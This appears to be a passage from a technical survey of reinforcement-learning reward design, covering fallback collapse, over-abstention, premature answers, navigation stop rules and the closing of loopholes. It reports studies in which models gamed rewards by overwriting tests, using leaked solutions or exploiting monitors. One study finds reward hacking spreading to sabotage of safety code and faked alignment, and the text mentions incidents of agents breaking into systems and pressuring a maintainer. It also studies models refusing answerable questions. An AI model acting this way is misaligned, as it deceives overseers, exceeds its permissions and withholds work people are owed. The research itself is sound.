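While $h$ is below $c$, the first gradient is negative, so training makes attempts rarer. The second gradient is proportional to $a$, so learning also slows, as it did for the policy that waited for a scripted answer.

Suppose a beginner policy attempts the task half the time and succeeds in 5 percent of its attempts, with $c = 0.4$. If training follows these gradients exactly, the success rate eventually reaches 40 percent, and attempting becomes the better choice. But by then the policy attempts the task in only about 0.6 percent of episodes, and reaching that point takes roughly 50 times as long as it would for a policy that always attempts. The prospects are worse with real samples, because at that attempt rate only about 9 percent of 16-episode groups would contain an attempt.

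### Collapse in a maze

Arora and colleagues observed this collapse in SafeMaze, a navigation task on a 15-by-15 grid. The agent succeeds if it reaches the goal within 50 steps. It can also fall back by walking to a safe square along a passage that is always clear. Hitting a wall or running out of time is an error. The policy was a small neural network that had already practised both routes a little.

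With $c = 0.4$, both GRPO and RLOO reached a 100 percent fallback rate within a few updates and stopped solving mazes. RLOO, a relative of GRPO, compares each attempt with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. The team then varied the fallback reward for RLOO.

| Fallback reward $c$ | Result of training with RLOO |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | The fallback nearly disappears, and errors are frequent |
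| 0.2 | Some success, but progress soon stops and the fallback remains the most common outcome |
| 0.3 or more | The policy always falls back |

The results match the threshold rule when it is applied to the policy's initial success rate, which was close to 0.2. A reward of 0.1 was worth less than the policy's early attempts, and a reward of 0.3 was worth more. But every maze can be solved within the time limit, so a policy that learned to solve them all would earn 1.

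A bonus for varied behaviour, a common remedy for poor exploration, did not help. GRPO collapsed to the fallback at every bonus size tested. RLOO did the same with small and medium bonuses, and ended in error every time with the largest.

### Why the policy does not come back

Arora and colleagues explain why a policy stays at the fallback once it gets there. Let $p_S$, $p_F$ and $p_E$ be the probabilities of success, fallback and error on one task. For each outcome $o$, let $g_o$ be the gradient of $\log p_o$, the direction that makes that outcome more likely. By the chain rule, $\nabla p_o = p_o\, g_o$. The three probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients cancel:

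$$p_S\, g_S + p_F\, g_F + p_E\, g_E = 0.$$

The average reward is $p_S + c\,p_F$, and its gradient is $p_S\, g_S + c\, p_F\, g_F$. Using the cancellation to replace $p_F\, g_F$ gives

$$\nabla J = (1-c)\,p_S\, g_S - c\,p_E\, g_E.$$

Both terms contain the probability of an outcome other than the fallback. If the directions $g_o$ have length at most $G$, the gradient has length at most $G(1-p_F)$. For a policy that falls back 99.9 percent of the time, the gradient's length is therefore at most a thousandth of $G$, even if success would bring far more reward than the fallback.

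The same bound holds near any outcome, including success, where a vanishing gradient does no harm. The proposition therefore explains why a collapsed policy recovers slowly, but the threshold calculation is needed to explain why it collapses. The proof also assumes exact gradients. When gradients are estimated from samples, a policy that nearly always falls back usually produces groups in which every attempt earns $c$, and these groups provide no learning signal.

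### A logarithmic objective

The team's remedy, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward with

$$J_{\log} = (1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E).$$

The first term rewards success, and the second rewards anything but an error. The gradient is

$$\nabla J_{\log} = (1-c)\,g_S - c\,\frac{p_E}{1-p_E}\,g_E.$$

As the policy approaches always choosing the fallback, $p_E$ goes to zero and the second term disappears. The first term no longer contains the factor $p_S$, so the push towards success does not weaken as success becomes rarer, provided that $g_S$ does not shrink to zero. For a policy with one adjustable number per outcome, the length of $g_S$ approaches $\sqrt{2}$ in this limit.

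In practice, the algorithm divides the credit for success by the number of successes in the group, and the credit for avoiding errors by the number of attempts that avoided them. Suppose a group of 16 has one success, eight fallbacks and seven errors, with $c = 0.4$. The table gives the total advantage of each outcome relative to the group average, leaving out the team's small smoothing constant.

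| Objective | Success | Fallbacks | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | +0.74 | +1.10 | −1.84 |
| Logarithmic | +0.58 | −0.14 | −0.44 |

Maximizing the average reward makes falling back more likely, while maximizing the logarithmic objective makes it slightly less likely and gives positive weight only to the one success.

The new objective also changes what the best policy is. If attempts at a task succeed with a fixed probability $h$ below $c$, the average reward is highest when the policy never attempts it. The logarithmic objective is highest when the policy attempts it with probability

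$$a = \frac{1-c}{1-h}.$$

For $h = 0.2$ and $c = 0.4$, that is 75 percent of the time. The policy keeps practising tasks on which the stated reward favours giving up, and it makes errors in the process.

The practice depends on finding successes. A group of attempts with no successes still pushes the policy towards the fallback, so high values of $c$ need larger groups. At $c = 0.8$ in SafeMaze, training collapsed with 16 or 32 attempts per update, even with the logarithmic objective, and kept some success only with 64.

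### Mathematics and Minesweeper

Arora and colleagues trained two small language models on mathematics problems, with "I don't know" as the fallback. They trained each model on five values of $c$ at once and added a sentence to every problem that told the model how cautious to be. On AIME problems, the 4-billion-parameter model gave a wrong answer 79.1 percent of the time when $c$ was 0 and 8.9 percent of the time when $c$ was 0.8. Its success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. Since it solved at most 20.9 percent of the problems when $c$ was 0, it lost at least one in seven of its correct answers.

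The 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to abstain on every training problem under ordinary RLOO with $c = 0.4$. Under GracefulRL, the same model ended training with 21 percent success and 58 percent abstention.

The team also tried keeping RLOO and tying the fallback reward to the model's current success rate, so that falling back never gave more reward than an average attempt. This avoided constant abstention, but both models ended up abstaining rarely or not at all. The smaller model abstained on less than 0.5 percent of problems after about 260 steps. The larger one first learned to abstain on about 30 percent, then abruptly stopped near step 850.

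In Minesweeper, the policy uncovers squares on a six-by-six board with six hidden mines. Uncovering all the safe squares is a success, hitting a mine is an error, and reaching the turn limit without doing either is the fallback. The fallback takes hardly any skill, because the policy may name a square that is already uncovered, which uses up a turn without risk. The table gives results on 500 new boards, in percent, and the average three-outcome reward calculated from them.

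| Training | $c$ | Success | Error | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0 | 67.4 | 17.0 | 0.67 |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0 | 13.4 | 0.71 |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4 | 6.0 | 0.86 |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6 | 5.6 | 0.89 |
| RLOO | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 |

At $c = 0.5$, rewarding the fallback raised success by 10 points. Arora and colleagues suggest that a policy that learns to avoid mines also reaches positions where the board is easier to finish. The policy trained on success alone made most of its errors late in the game, when a safe move earned nothing and a gamble might still win. But at $c = 0.25$ success didn't improve, and the table appears to report one training run per row, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

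### Silence on questions the model can answer

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, found the same collapse in a model that already had the necessary skill. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, with a penalty large enough that answering everything would lose points. Within ten updates, the median probability that the model would answer each of 500 easy questions held out of training fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time.

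The reward signal from the hard questions caused the model to stop answering the easy ones. When Che and colleagues removed that signal and changed nothing else, the model kept answering. They also prove that a policy with a separate parameter for each question does not collapse this way under ordinary policy gradients. A language model uses the same parameters for all questions, so learning to abstain on hard ones can lower the probability of answering any question.

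Designers often add a penalty to keep the policy close to the starting model. Che and colleagues show that the gradient of the usual penalty contains the same vanishing factor as the reward gradient, so both shrink together. A 7-billion-parameter model did recover, but only after about 6,000 updates of near-silence, and they ran that experiment once.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which gave the lone copied kernel its large advantage, also removes the effect of the penalty's size when a group contains one answer and otherwise only abstentions. A right answer then gains as much as a wrong one loses, so training favours answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds one half. With a penalty of 4.5, the designers wanted that threshold to be 0.82.

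Che and colleagues' remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. After training, the software withholds low-confidence answers. This keeps the model practising, but if the reward depends only on accurate confidence, the model can earn more by failing on purpose. Suppose the reward is 1 minus the squared gap between the reported confidence and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 30 percent of the time and reports this accurately earns 0.79 on average. If it always answers wrongly and reports zero confidence, it earns 1. A large enough extra reward for correct answers removes this advantage.

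### Answering too early

A policy can also fail by committing to an answer too soon. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* tested agents that gather visual evidence before answering. In one task, an agent lifts cups to find a red cylinder. If it has lifted two of four cups without finding the cylinder, a guess is right half the time. Lifting one more cup would show where the cylinder is, though the delay would slightly discount the reward.

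Before each action, the agents listed which answers remained possible. Depending on the model and the test, the untrained models still answered on 3 to 68 percent of the turns when their own list named several possibilities and the evidence was insufficient.

Under a reward for correct answers, lifting another cup earns more on average than guessing. But a lucky guess earns full reward, and GRPO then credits every step of that episode, including the decision to stop looking. Training on this reward lowered average accuracy by 1.0 percentage point with GRPO and by 5.1 points with PPO.

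The researchers instead had the simulator calculate, at every turn, how likely each answer was given the evidence so far. In the cup example, answering early loses about 7 points whether or not the guess is right, and lifting another useful cup loses almost nothing. After this training, the agents answered against their own lists on only 0.1 to 2.2 percent of such turns, and average accuracy rose by 17.1 points. The share of answers that came too early fell from 76–87 percent to 44–46 percent.

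A rule in the harness was a weaker substitute. It rejected the agent's first answer and asked it to check its evidence. The rule raised the untrained models' accuracy by 6 to 11 points on RoboQuest but changed it by less than 2 points on the other two tests. The harness can't interpret the observations, so it makes the same request whether or not the evidence is sufficient.

Training agents to wait can leave more episodes unanswered when waiting brings no new evidence. On the games used for training, the agents left 7 percent of episodes unanswered before training and 19 percent after. Almost all of these were Minesweeper games, in which many of the agents' later moves revealed nothing.

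### Quitting to save the budget

A penalty for using too many resources can give a policy an incentive to quit early. In *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*, Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a controller that guides another model's reasoning and decides when to end it. They warn that if the reward only penalises exceeding the token budget, the controller can avoid the penalty by stopping before a question is solved.

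Suppose the penalty is half the fraction by which the model exceeds its budget. Continuing until it is 40 percent over budget earns 0.8 if the answer is right and −0.2 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability $q$ of being right, the expected reward for continuing is $q - 0.2$. Quitting early with a wrong answer earns 0, so quitting is better whenever $q$ is below 20 percent.

Xia and colleagues added a penalty for wrong answers that leave part of the budget unused. With the same numbers, quitting with 80 percent of the budget left earns −0.4, so continuing is better whatever the value of $q$. On problems from the 2024 AIME, with the largest budget of about 12,500 tokens, the controller trained with the full reward used an average of 10,012 tokens and reached 58.0 percent accuracy. Without the penalty, it stopped at 5,814 tokens and reached 42.0 percent.

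These averages don't show which questions the controller abandoned, but they fit the predicted incentive. A side effect of the added penalty is that, on questions the model can't solve, using up the whole budget earns more than admitting failure early.

### Trap or correct response

Under the stated reward, an unskilled policy can be right to take the fallback every time. In SafeMaze with $c = 0.4$, the beginner earned about twice as much from the safe square as from attempting the maze. By choosing 0.4, the designers ranked a safe retreat above an attempt with a 20 percent chance of success. If they had to deploy the beginner that same day, retreating every time would match the preference they stated.

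The AIME results support this view. With $c = 0.8$, the cautious model solved at most 17.8 percent of the problems and got 8.9 percent wrong, so its average reward was at most about 0.76. Replying "I don't know" to every problem would have earned 0.80, more than the policy that Arora and colleagues present as a success. Most users would probably still prefer their model, which would mean they value a correct answer more highly than $c = 0.8$ implies.

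But training is meant to improve the policy's skill, so constant fallback should be compared with what a better policy would earn. In Minesweeper, constant fallback earned 0.50, while another training method reached 0.86 from the same starting model and with the same reward. Constant fallback was therefore a trap rather than an optimum. It was also a trap in SafeMaze, where a competent policy could earn 1.

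The abstention that Che and colleagues observed was a poor choice even at the model's current skill. Throughout training, attempting the easy questions would have earned more reward than abstaining. On those questions, the model failed to use an ability it already had. This falls outside the definition of a degenerate strategy because the fallback did not earn more than trying.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a case that is harder to classify. The model abstained at least 99 percent of the time when the penalty was so large that answers had to be right 90 percent of the time to gain points on average. When the penalty was small, the model kept answering, but its accuracy rose only to about 79 percent, so under the large penalty answering everything would have lost points even after practice. The model also abstained on problems that it had solved in all eight tries before training.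 Answering only those might have earned more than abstaining, but eight successes are weak evidence of 90 percent reliability, because a model that is right 80 percent of the time would still get all eight tries right about one time in six.

Whether constant fallback counts as degenerate also depends on the intended task. If the designers want a policy that solves what it can and hands over the rest, a policy that hands over everything is degenerate, even when the reward makes that optimal. They should then change the reward, not the training algorithm. *Abstain-R1* (2026) did this by penalising abstention on questions known to be answerable. Without the penalty, the model refused many questions it should have answered. A penalty of 1 reduced false refusals and raised accuracy more than a penalty of 0.5 did, and the model still performed well on unanswerable questions. Such a penalty requires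 designers to know in advance which questions are answerable, and an answerable question may still be beyond the model's ability.

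## What a policy must learn once the loophole is closed

Closing a loophole changes which behaviour earns the most reward, but the policy still has to learn whatever the loophole let it skip. Robot navigation is the clearest case, because researchers have scored the same agents with and without a rule that did part of the task for them.

### Reaching the goal and recognising it

In a typical navigation test, a simulated robot starts at a random spot in an unfamiliar house and has to find a target such as the kitchen. The simulator stores the kitchen's location, so it can end the episode and record a success as soon as the robot gets there. If it does, the robot can score by wandering until it happens to enter the kitchen.

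In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018), Anderson, Chang and colleagues advised against automatically counting a robot as successful when it reaches the goal, because this doesn't test whether the robot understands that it has arrived. They recommended giving the robot a stop action called "DONE". The simulator judges the robot's position when the robot takes this action. A robot that never takes it fails, even if it reached the goal earlier. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) also requires a stop action for robots that search for objects, as does *SuperNav-1.5* (2026).

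*Bayesian Relational Memory for Semantic Visual Navigation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) tested five agents under both rules in House3D, a collection of simulated houses. Each agent had up to 1,000 steps to find a given type of room in a house it had never seen. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Agent | Simulator declares success | Agent must stop by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 13.0 | 1.8 |
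| Basic trained policy | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Basic policy with room labels | 22.4 | 8.2 |
| Policy with a learned planner | 37.0 | 14.5 |
| Policy with a memory of which rooms adjoin | 41.1 | 17.3 |

Random moves found the right room 13 percent of the time when the simulator handled recognition. With only 300 steps, they found it 7.2 percent of the time, so wandering succeeds more often when the time limit is longer. On tasks whose shortest plan had three stages, the basic trained policy did no better than random moves, succeeding 7.6 percent of the time compared with 9.1 percent.

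The random agent had learned nothing, so its 13 percent measures how much reward the loophole provides without any learning. The stop rule removes most of that reward. The best agent did almost ten times as well as the random agent under the stop rule, compared with about three times as well under automatic success.

Wu and colleagues didn't retrain the policies for the stricter rule. Instead, they used a separate image classifier to detect when the robot was in the target room, which worked much better than adding a stop action to the policy's actions. The drop in scores therefore shows how much the original results relied on the simulator to detect arrival, but not how well a policy would do if trained under the stop rule.

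### Why stopping is still difficult

Researchers can measure the missing skill by letting the policy choose the movements and the simulator choose when to stop. *Learning to Stop* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2020) did this for an agent that follows written directions through street views of New York. *Learning to Map for Active Semantic Goal Navigation* (Georgakis, Bucher and colleagues, 2021) did it for an agent that searches homes for objects, and *AlphaNav* (Karim, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) did it for one that follows directions indoors. The tasks differ too much to compare across rows, but the gap within each row is large.

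| System | Success with its own stops | Success with perfect stops |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues, 2020 | 19.5% | 61.0% |
| Georgakis and colleagues, 2021 | 32.7% | 50.8% |
| Karim and colleagues, 2026 | 53.6% | 72.5% |

Xiang and colleagues point out that an agent stops only once per episode, so stopping makes up a tiny part of the training examples. Yet a wrong stop, unlike a wrong turn, can't be corrected later. When they gave stopping no extra weight in training, success fell from 19.5 to 12.7 percent. Perfect directions, by comparison, raised it only to 30.6 percent.

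In AlphaNav, stopping too early was a bigger problem than walking past the goal. Over three training runs, the robot stopped without coming within 3 metres of the goal in 34.0 percent of episodes, and it passed within 3 metres but still failed in 8.9 percent. More than half of the gain from perfect stops must therefore come from letting the robot keep searching when it would have stopped too soon. Adjusting how confident the robot had to be before stopping hardly helped, as success stayed between 51.6 and 53.3 percent across the thresholds that Karim and colleagues tried.

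The difficulty seems to lie in recognising that the goal has been reached, not in choosing what to do there. In *StopWatch*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to find named objects. It came within 0.25 metres of one in 76 percent of episodes but succeeded in only 52 percent. When the team told the policy before each action which objects were in view and how far away the goal was, it succeeded in 89 percent.

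Both of these 2026 systems learned from demonstrations and corrected examples instead of rewards. Their results show how hard the skill is, but not whether a policy would learn it through reinforcement learning after a designer removes automatic success.

GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, makes fewer of these mistakes. In *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave it 100 sets of written directions, a camera view and simple movement commands, with no further training. In three runs at a high reasoning setting, it succeeded on 79, 81 and 84 tasks. It entered the 3-metre success zone but failed to finish there on 3, 3 and 1 tasks, and never entered it on 18, 16 and 15. Counting every entry into the zone as a success would therefore have added at most three tasks to any run.

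The model took the stop action in 96 to 99 tasks per run, so in at least 12 of them it signalled arrival without having reached the goal. In one case it stopped 14.5 metres away, in front of a fireplace and pale seating that it had apparently mistaken for the similar ones in its directions. It completed the same task in the other two runs.

### The waiting example without its script

Closing one loophole can expose another before the policy reaches the intended skill. In the earlier example, a policy could read a clue, guess at once, or wait five steps for a scripted answer that was right 80 percent of the time. Suppose the designers now delete the script, so that a policy that never answers fails. The average returns become:

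| Strategy | With the script | Without the script |
|---|---|---|
| Read the clue and use it | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Wait | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Guess at once | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Read the clue and ignore it | 0.48 | 0.48 |

A policy that used to wait can now raise its training reward from −0.10 to 0.50 by learning to guess. The rise looks like recovery on a reward curve, but the policy still reads no clues, and its answers are less accurate than the script's were.

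Reading a clue reduces the reward by 0.02, so reading earns more reward than guessing only if the clue raises accuracy above 52 percent. To reach that accuracy, the policy has to use more than 5 percent of the clues it reads, instead of the 55 percent needed for reading to beat waiting.

Guessing is therefore much easier to escape than waiting was. Clumsy reading yields at most 0.02 less than guessing, whereas it yielded up to 0.22 less than waiting. Suppose a policy guesses and reads equally often but uses only 2 percent of the clues it reads. If training follows the exact gradients and each choice has its own parameter, reading first falls to about 42 percent of attempts. By then the policy uses 5 percent of the clues, and reading then becomes more frequent.

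In real training, the policy learns only from samples, and each answer is either right or wrong. The policy would need about 1,250 attempts of each kind before a difference of 0.02 was as large as its standard error. Before then, chance could easily push it towards guessing.

A policy that learned to wait in 99.5 percent of attempts will keep waiting at first after the script is removed. Only about 8 percent of groups of 16 attempts will then contain anything else. In the other groups, every attempt earns −0.10, so they provide no training signal for GRPO. Designers may do better to restart from a version of the model that had not yet learned to wait.

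### What else removal changes

In this example, deleting the script only removed a trap, but a deletion like this can also change which strategy is best. If the script had been right 99 percent of the time, waiting would have been optimal, and deleting the script would have made reading optimal instead.

Closing the loophole often also makes success harder to find. Suppose a robot needs 20 moves to reach a goal, and an untrained policy picks the stop action a quarter of the time. Even if every move is in the right direction, the robot reaches the goal without stopping early only 0.3 percent of the time ($0.75^{20}$). It must then stop there, so about 0.08 percent of attempts succeed. About one in 80 groups of 16 attempts contains a success. With automatic success at the goal and no stop action, the same moves would succeed every time.

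*Maco-RL* reports that, during an early training run, coding agents found reference solutions left exposed in the environment. The agents used these solutions in 12.33 percent of all attempts at CodeWorld, a set of tasks about adding features to software, and in 42.84 percent of the attempts that earned reward. The team then removed the leaks it had identified and protected the test files against tampering. If the attempts that relied on a leak would have failed without it, the policy lost more than two-fifths of its rewarded attempts.

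Honest successes on these tasks were already scarce. The team screened the usable CodeWorld tasks with another model, which failed all eight attempts on 82.66 percent of them. Sampling all tasks equally would therefore use most of the compute on groups of attempts with no successes to learn from.

The team instead reserved a fixed share of attempts for unsolved tasks and spent most of the rest on tasks that the policy solved occasionally. If the policy had recently solved a task with frequency $p$, the task received the weight

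$$w = \exp\left[-\frac{(p - 0.25)^2}{2 \times 0.25^2}\right].$$

This weight is 1 for a task solved in two of eight attempts and about 0.01 for one solved every time. After 25 training steps, the policy passed 42.9 percent of the tests on a separate benchmark of feature development, compared with 39.8 percent under equal sampling. The difference could be due to chance, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −2.2 to 8.5 points. Equal sampling solved 33 previously unsolved tasks, while the new method solved 15. Concentrating on partly solved tasks seems to give the policy more to learn from, but to make it explore fewer of the hardest ones.

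Once designers close the highest-reward loophole, the next one may become the best available strategy. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained a program to block the catastrophic actions of game-playing agents, but in a game with more complicated catastrophes, the agent found cases that the program failed to block. Similarly, Baronio and colleagues' stronger kernel-writing model replaced the easy operations and left the hard one to PyTorch.

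In the *Maco-RL* runs, the exposed solutions lay in several places, so if only one copy had been deleted, the agents would probably have turned to another. In the project's office tasks, a lenient language-model grader penalised invalid tool calls too lightly, and the reward repeatedly collapsed. The team strengthened the checks, shortened the attempts and began ending episodes with zero reward after a malformed call. Training then stayed stable for the next 100 steps. The team made these changes together, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

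### Penalties from a monitor

Designers who can't remove a loophole may try to detect its use and penalise it. Wong and colleagues tested this in their coding environment, where a model could overwrite the tests used to grade its work. They ran each setting ten times and used two kinds of monitor. One was a second language model that judged the answers, and the other was a probe, a small classifier applied to the policy's internal activity.

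With ordinary penalties, most runs still ended in reward hacking. The team then disabled the loophole and tested how well the models could program. Models trained with the language-model judge did only slightly better than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe did slightly worse. Models that had trained without the loophole did far better than either group.

The reward values give some idea of how accurate a monitor has to be. Code that compiles earns 0.5 and passing the tests earns 3.0, and suppose that the monitor deducts 3.0 from every answer it flags. Let $q$ be the monitor's accuracy on both hacks and honest answers, and let $h$ be the policy's honest success rate. If the monitor's errors are random, the average rewards are

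$$\text{hack: } 3.5 - 3q, \qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.5 + 3h - 3(1-q).$$

An honest attempt earns more than a hack when $q > 1 - h/2$. The policy in these runs solved about 35 percent of problems ($h \approx 0.35$) when hacking began to rise sharply, so the monitor's accuracy $q$ would have to exceed 82.5 percent. At 90 percent accuracy, a hack earns 0.80 and an honest attempt earns 1.25.

Real monitors did worse than simulated ones that had similar accuracy but made random errors, so a monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how much protection it would give. Light or infrequent penalties also failed to stop the hacking. But in the harshest setting, where the penalty grew with the monitor's score and was weighted at twice the reward for correct code, 40 percent of runs collapsed into giving only incorrect answers. Wong and colleagues count this as a way of exploiting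 the monitor, and it meets the definition of a degenerate strategy if those answers earned more than honest attempts did.

The formula also helps to explain why easier problems reduced hacking. Before training, the model solved 20 percent of the hard problem set and 49 percent of the easy one. At the 20 percent rate, a monitor must be 90 percent accurate before solving problems honestly earns more reward than hacking, while at 49 percent it must be only about 76 percent accurate. Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor, with 60 percent of runs on the easy set ending in hacking, compared with all runs on the hard set. Training for twice as long on the easy set made little difference, so the easier problems did more than delay the hacking.

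The team then applied these lessons to two other tasks. In a medical chat, the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Better-designed monitors reduced this by 22 to 23 percentage points, to the rate found in models trained without the loophole. When the model wrote biographies, it could earn more reward by inventing details. The best language-model judge reduced this by 86 points, but the best probe reduced it by only 9. Because success varied so much with the task and the monitor, Wong and colleagues don't regard monitoring as a substitute for a carefully designed environment.

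### When a small change switches the best policy

Designers often adjust the reward only slightly, for example by adding a small penalty or bonus. Xu (2025) argues in *The Policy Cliff* that such a small change can abruptly switch the optimal policy when two or more actions are tied, or nearly tied, for best.

Xu assumes that the states and actions form compact spaces, a condition that any finite set meets. Small changes in the state or action must also have only small effects on what happens next. Rewards must be continuous, and the discount factor $\gamma$ must be below 1. Under these assumptions, the best achievable values cannot jump. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are two reward functions and $Q_1^*$ and $Q_2^*$ the action values under their optimal policies, then

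$$\max |Q_1^* - Q_2^*| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \max |R_1 - R_2|.$$

Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the rewards and $D$ the largest difference between the values. The immediate reward contributes at most $\delta$ to $D$, and later rewards contribute at most $\gamma D$. Therefore $D \le \delta + \gamma D$, so $D \le \delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, changing every reward by at most 0.001 changes every value by at most 0.1.

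The best policy can still change abruptly, because it depends only on which action has the highest value. In the waiting example, reading the clue earns 0.88. If the script is right 97.9 percent of the time, waiting earns 0.879 and the best policy never waits. If the script is right 98.1 percent of the time, waiting earns 0.881 and the best policy always waits, even though the best return has risen by only 0.001.

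This result concerns optimal policies, and training may not find one. A policy that already reads clues well would lose only 0.001 by continuing to do so, which is too little for ordinary training to change its behavior quickly. The theory therefore shows that a small correction to the reward can redirect a policy, but not whether or when it will.

Xu proves that entropy regularisation, a bonus for varied behaviour, makes the optimal policy change smoothly. With a bonus of strength $\tau$, the probability of each action is proportional to $\exp(Q/\tau)$. If $\tau = 0.01$ and reading and waiting are the only choices, the same improvement in the script raises the probability of waiting from about 47.5 to 52.5 percent. The policy also becomes less decisive, waiting almost half the time even when reading is better. The bonus doesn't guarantee good learning either, since in SafeMaze it failed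 to stop policies from collapsing into the fallback.

Designers have reason to make the penalty for a fallback larger than the bare minimum. If the penalty makes the fallback only slightly worse than an honest attempt, a small error in estimating the value of either can make the fallback optimal again.

### When learned exploitation spreads

Closing a loophole late may leave other effects of the earlier training in place. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found evidence of such effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used additional training documents or instructions to tell a language model how to exploit coding rewards, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding environments that had such weaknesses.

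The model learned the exploits and also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims, pretended to share its developers' goals, and tried to sabotage code for safety research. Ordinary safety training on chat-style conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but some misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

Three measures reduced the spread from reward exploits to other misbehaviour: preventing the exploits, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that exploiting the reward was acceptable in that setting. With the third measure, called inoculation prompting, the model still learned the exploits but showed much less of the other misbehaviour. This suggests that the spread depended partly on whether the model treated the exploit as forbidden, and not only on the reward it brought.

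The researchers had primed their model with knowledge of the exploits, and Wong and colleagues caution that this may affect how far the results carry over to other settings. Wong and colleagues saw exploitation emerge without priming in their own three environments, but they measured how often it occurred within each task, not whether it spread. They also mention two incidents from 2026 that others have suggested reward hacking may explain. In one, agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. In the other, an agent used false identities to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. These explanations were offered after the event, so they are much weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

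The Anthropic result is still a reason to look for loopholes before training starts. If a policy has already spent many steps exploiting one, designers should check its behaviour on other tasks as well, or return to an earlier version of the model.

### Choosing a remedy

Designers can delete a rule, penalize the policy for using it, withdraw it gradually or keep it. The waiting example shows how these choices affect a policy early in training, when it earns about 0.50 whether it guesses or reads poorly.

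| Treatment of the script | Average return from waiting | Correct answers while the policy waits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 0.70 | 80% |
| Charge 0.25 per use | 0.45 | 80% |
| Let it answer half the time | 0.30 | 40% |
| Delete it | −0.10 | 0% |

Deleting the rule is the simplest choice when the rule is a mistake, such as one that leaks a solution or lets the policy overwrite a test. The shortcut then earns no reward, and there is no need to estimate the right penalty. But if the rule also kept episodes going or protected the policy from harm, removing it suddenly early in training can leave the policy with hardly any successes. The agents that lost their masks and those that suddenly lost their shields both had this problem in some form.

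A penalty keeps the rule's protection in place during training, but it has to be large enough, as the drone experiments showed. In the waiting example, guessing beats waiting only when the penalty exceeds 0.20.

Gradual withdrawal lets the policy learn from its own choices while some help remains. If the script answers with probability $k$, waiting earns $0.80k - 0.10$. Once $k$ drops below 75 percent, that is less than the 0.50 a beginner earns by choosing. A beginner would therefore have no reason to stop waiting during the first quarter of a steady withdrawal. Carr and colleagues found far fewer violations with gradual withdrawal than with sudden removal, but they did not test a penalty for waiting.

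As with masks and shields, keeping the rule makes sense when it will stay in use and does work the policy was never meant to learn. A script that supplies the answer for the policy fails the second condition, even if it runs reliably.

None of these choices makes reading the clue more attractive than guessing, because the script affects neither action. To teach the intended skill, designers could remove the penalty for reading at first. Reading the clue and ignoring it would then earn 0.50, the same as guessing, and using it even occasionally would earn more. They could restore the penalty once the policy used clues regularly.

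Designers test what a finished policy has learned by running it on new tasks with all the harness rules on, then with each rule off in turn, then with all of them off. They score each run by task performance, not training reward. Wong and colleagues did this for one loophole when they disabled test overwriting before measuring how well their models could program.

The run with every rule off is necessary because one rule can hide a policy's reliance on another. Suppose a policy often fails to finish its answer. One rule forces an answer at the time limit, and another substitutes a random answer if none arrives. Switching off either rule alone may lower the score only a little, because the other still supplies an answer. The unfinished answers become visible only when both rules are off.

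It also helps to run an agent that acts at random under the same rules. In House3D, this would have shown that automatic success added 13 unearned points. The tests need enough episodes to detect the differences that matter. Designers need about 1,600 episodes in each condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 45 percent, or fewer if they can replay the same starting situations. Where a rule prevents physical harm, they should run the test in a simulator and count how often the rule intervenes on the real machine.
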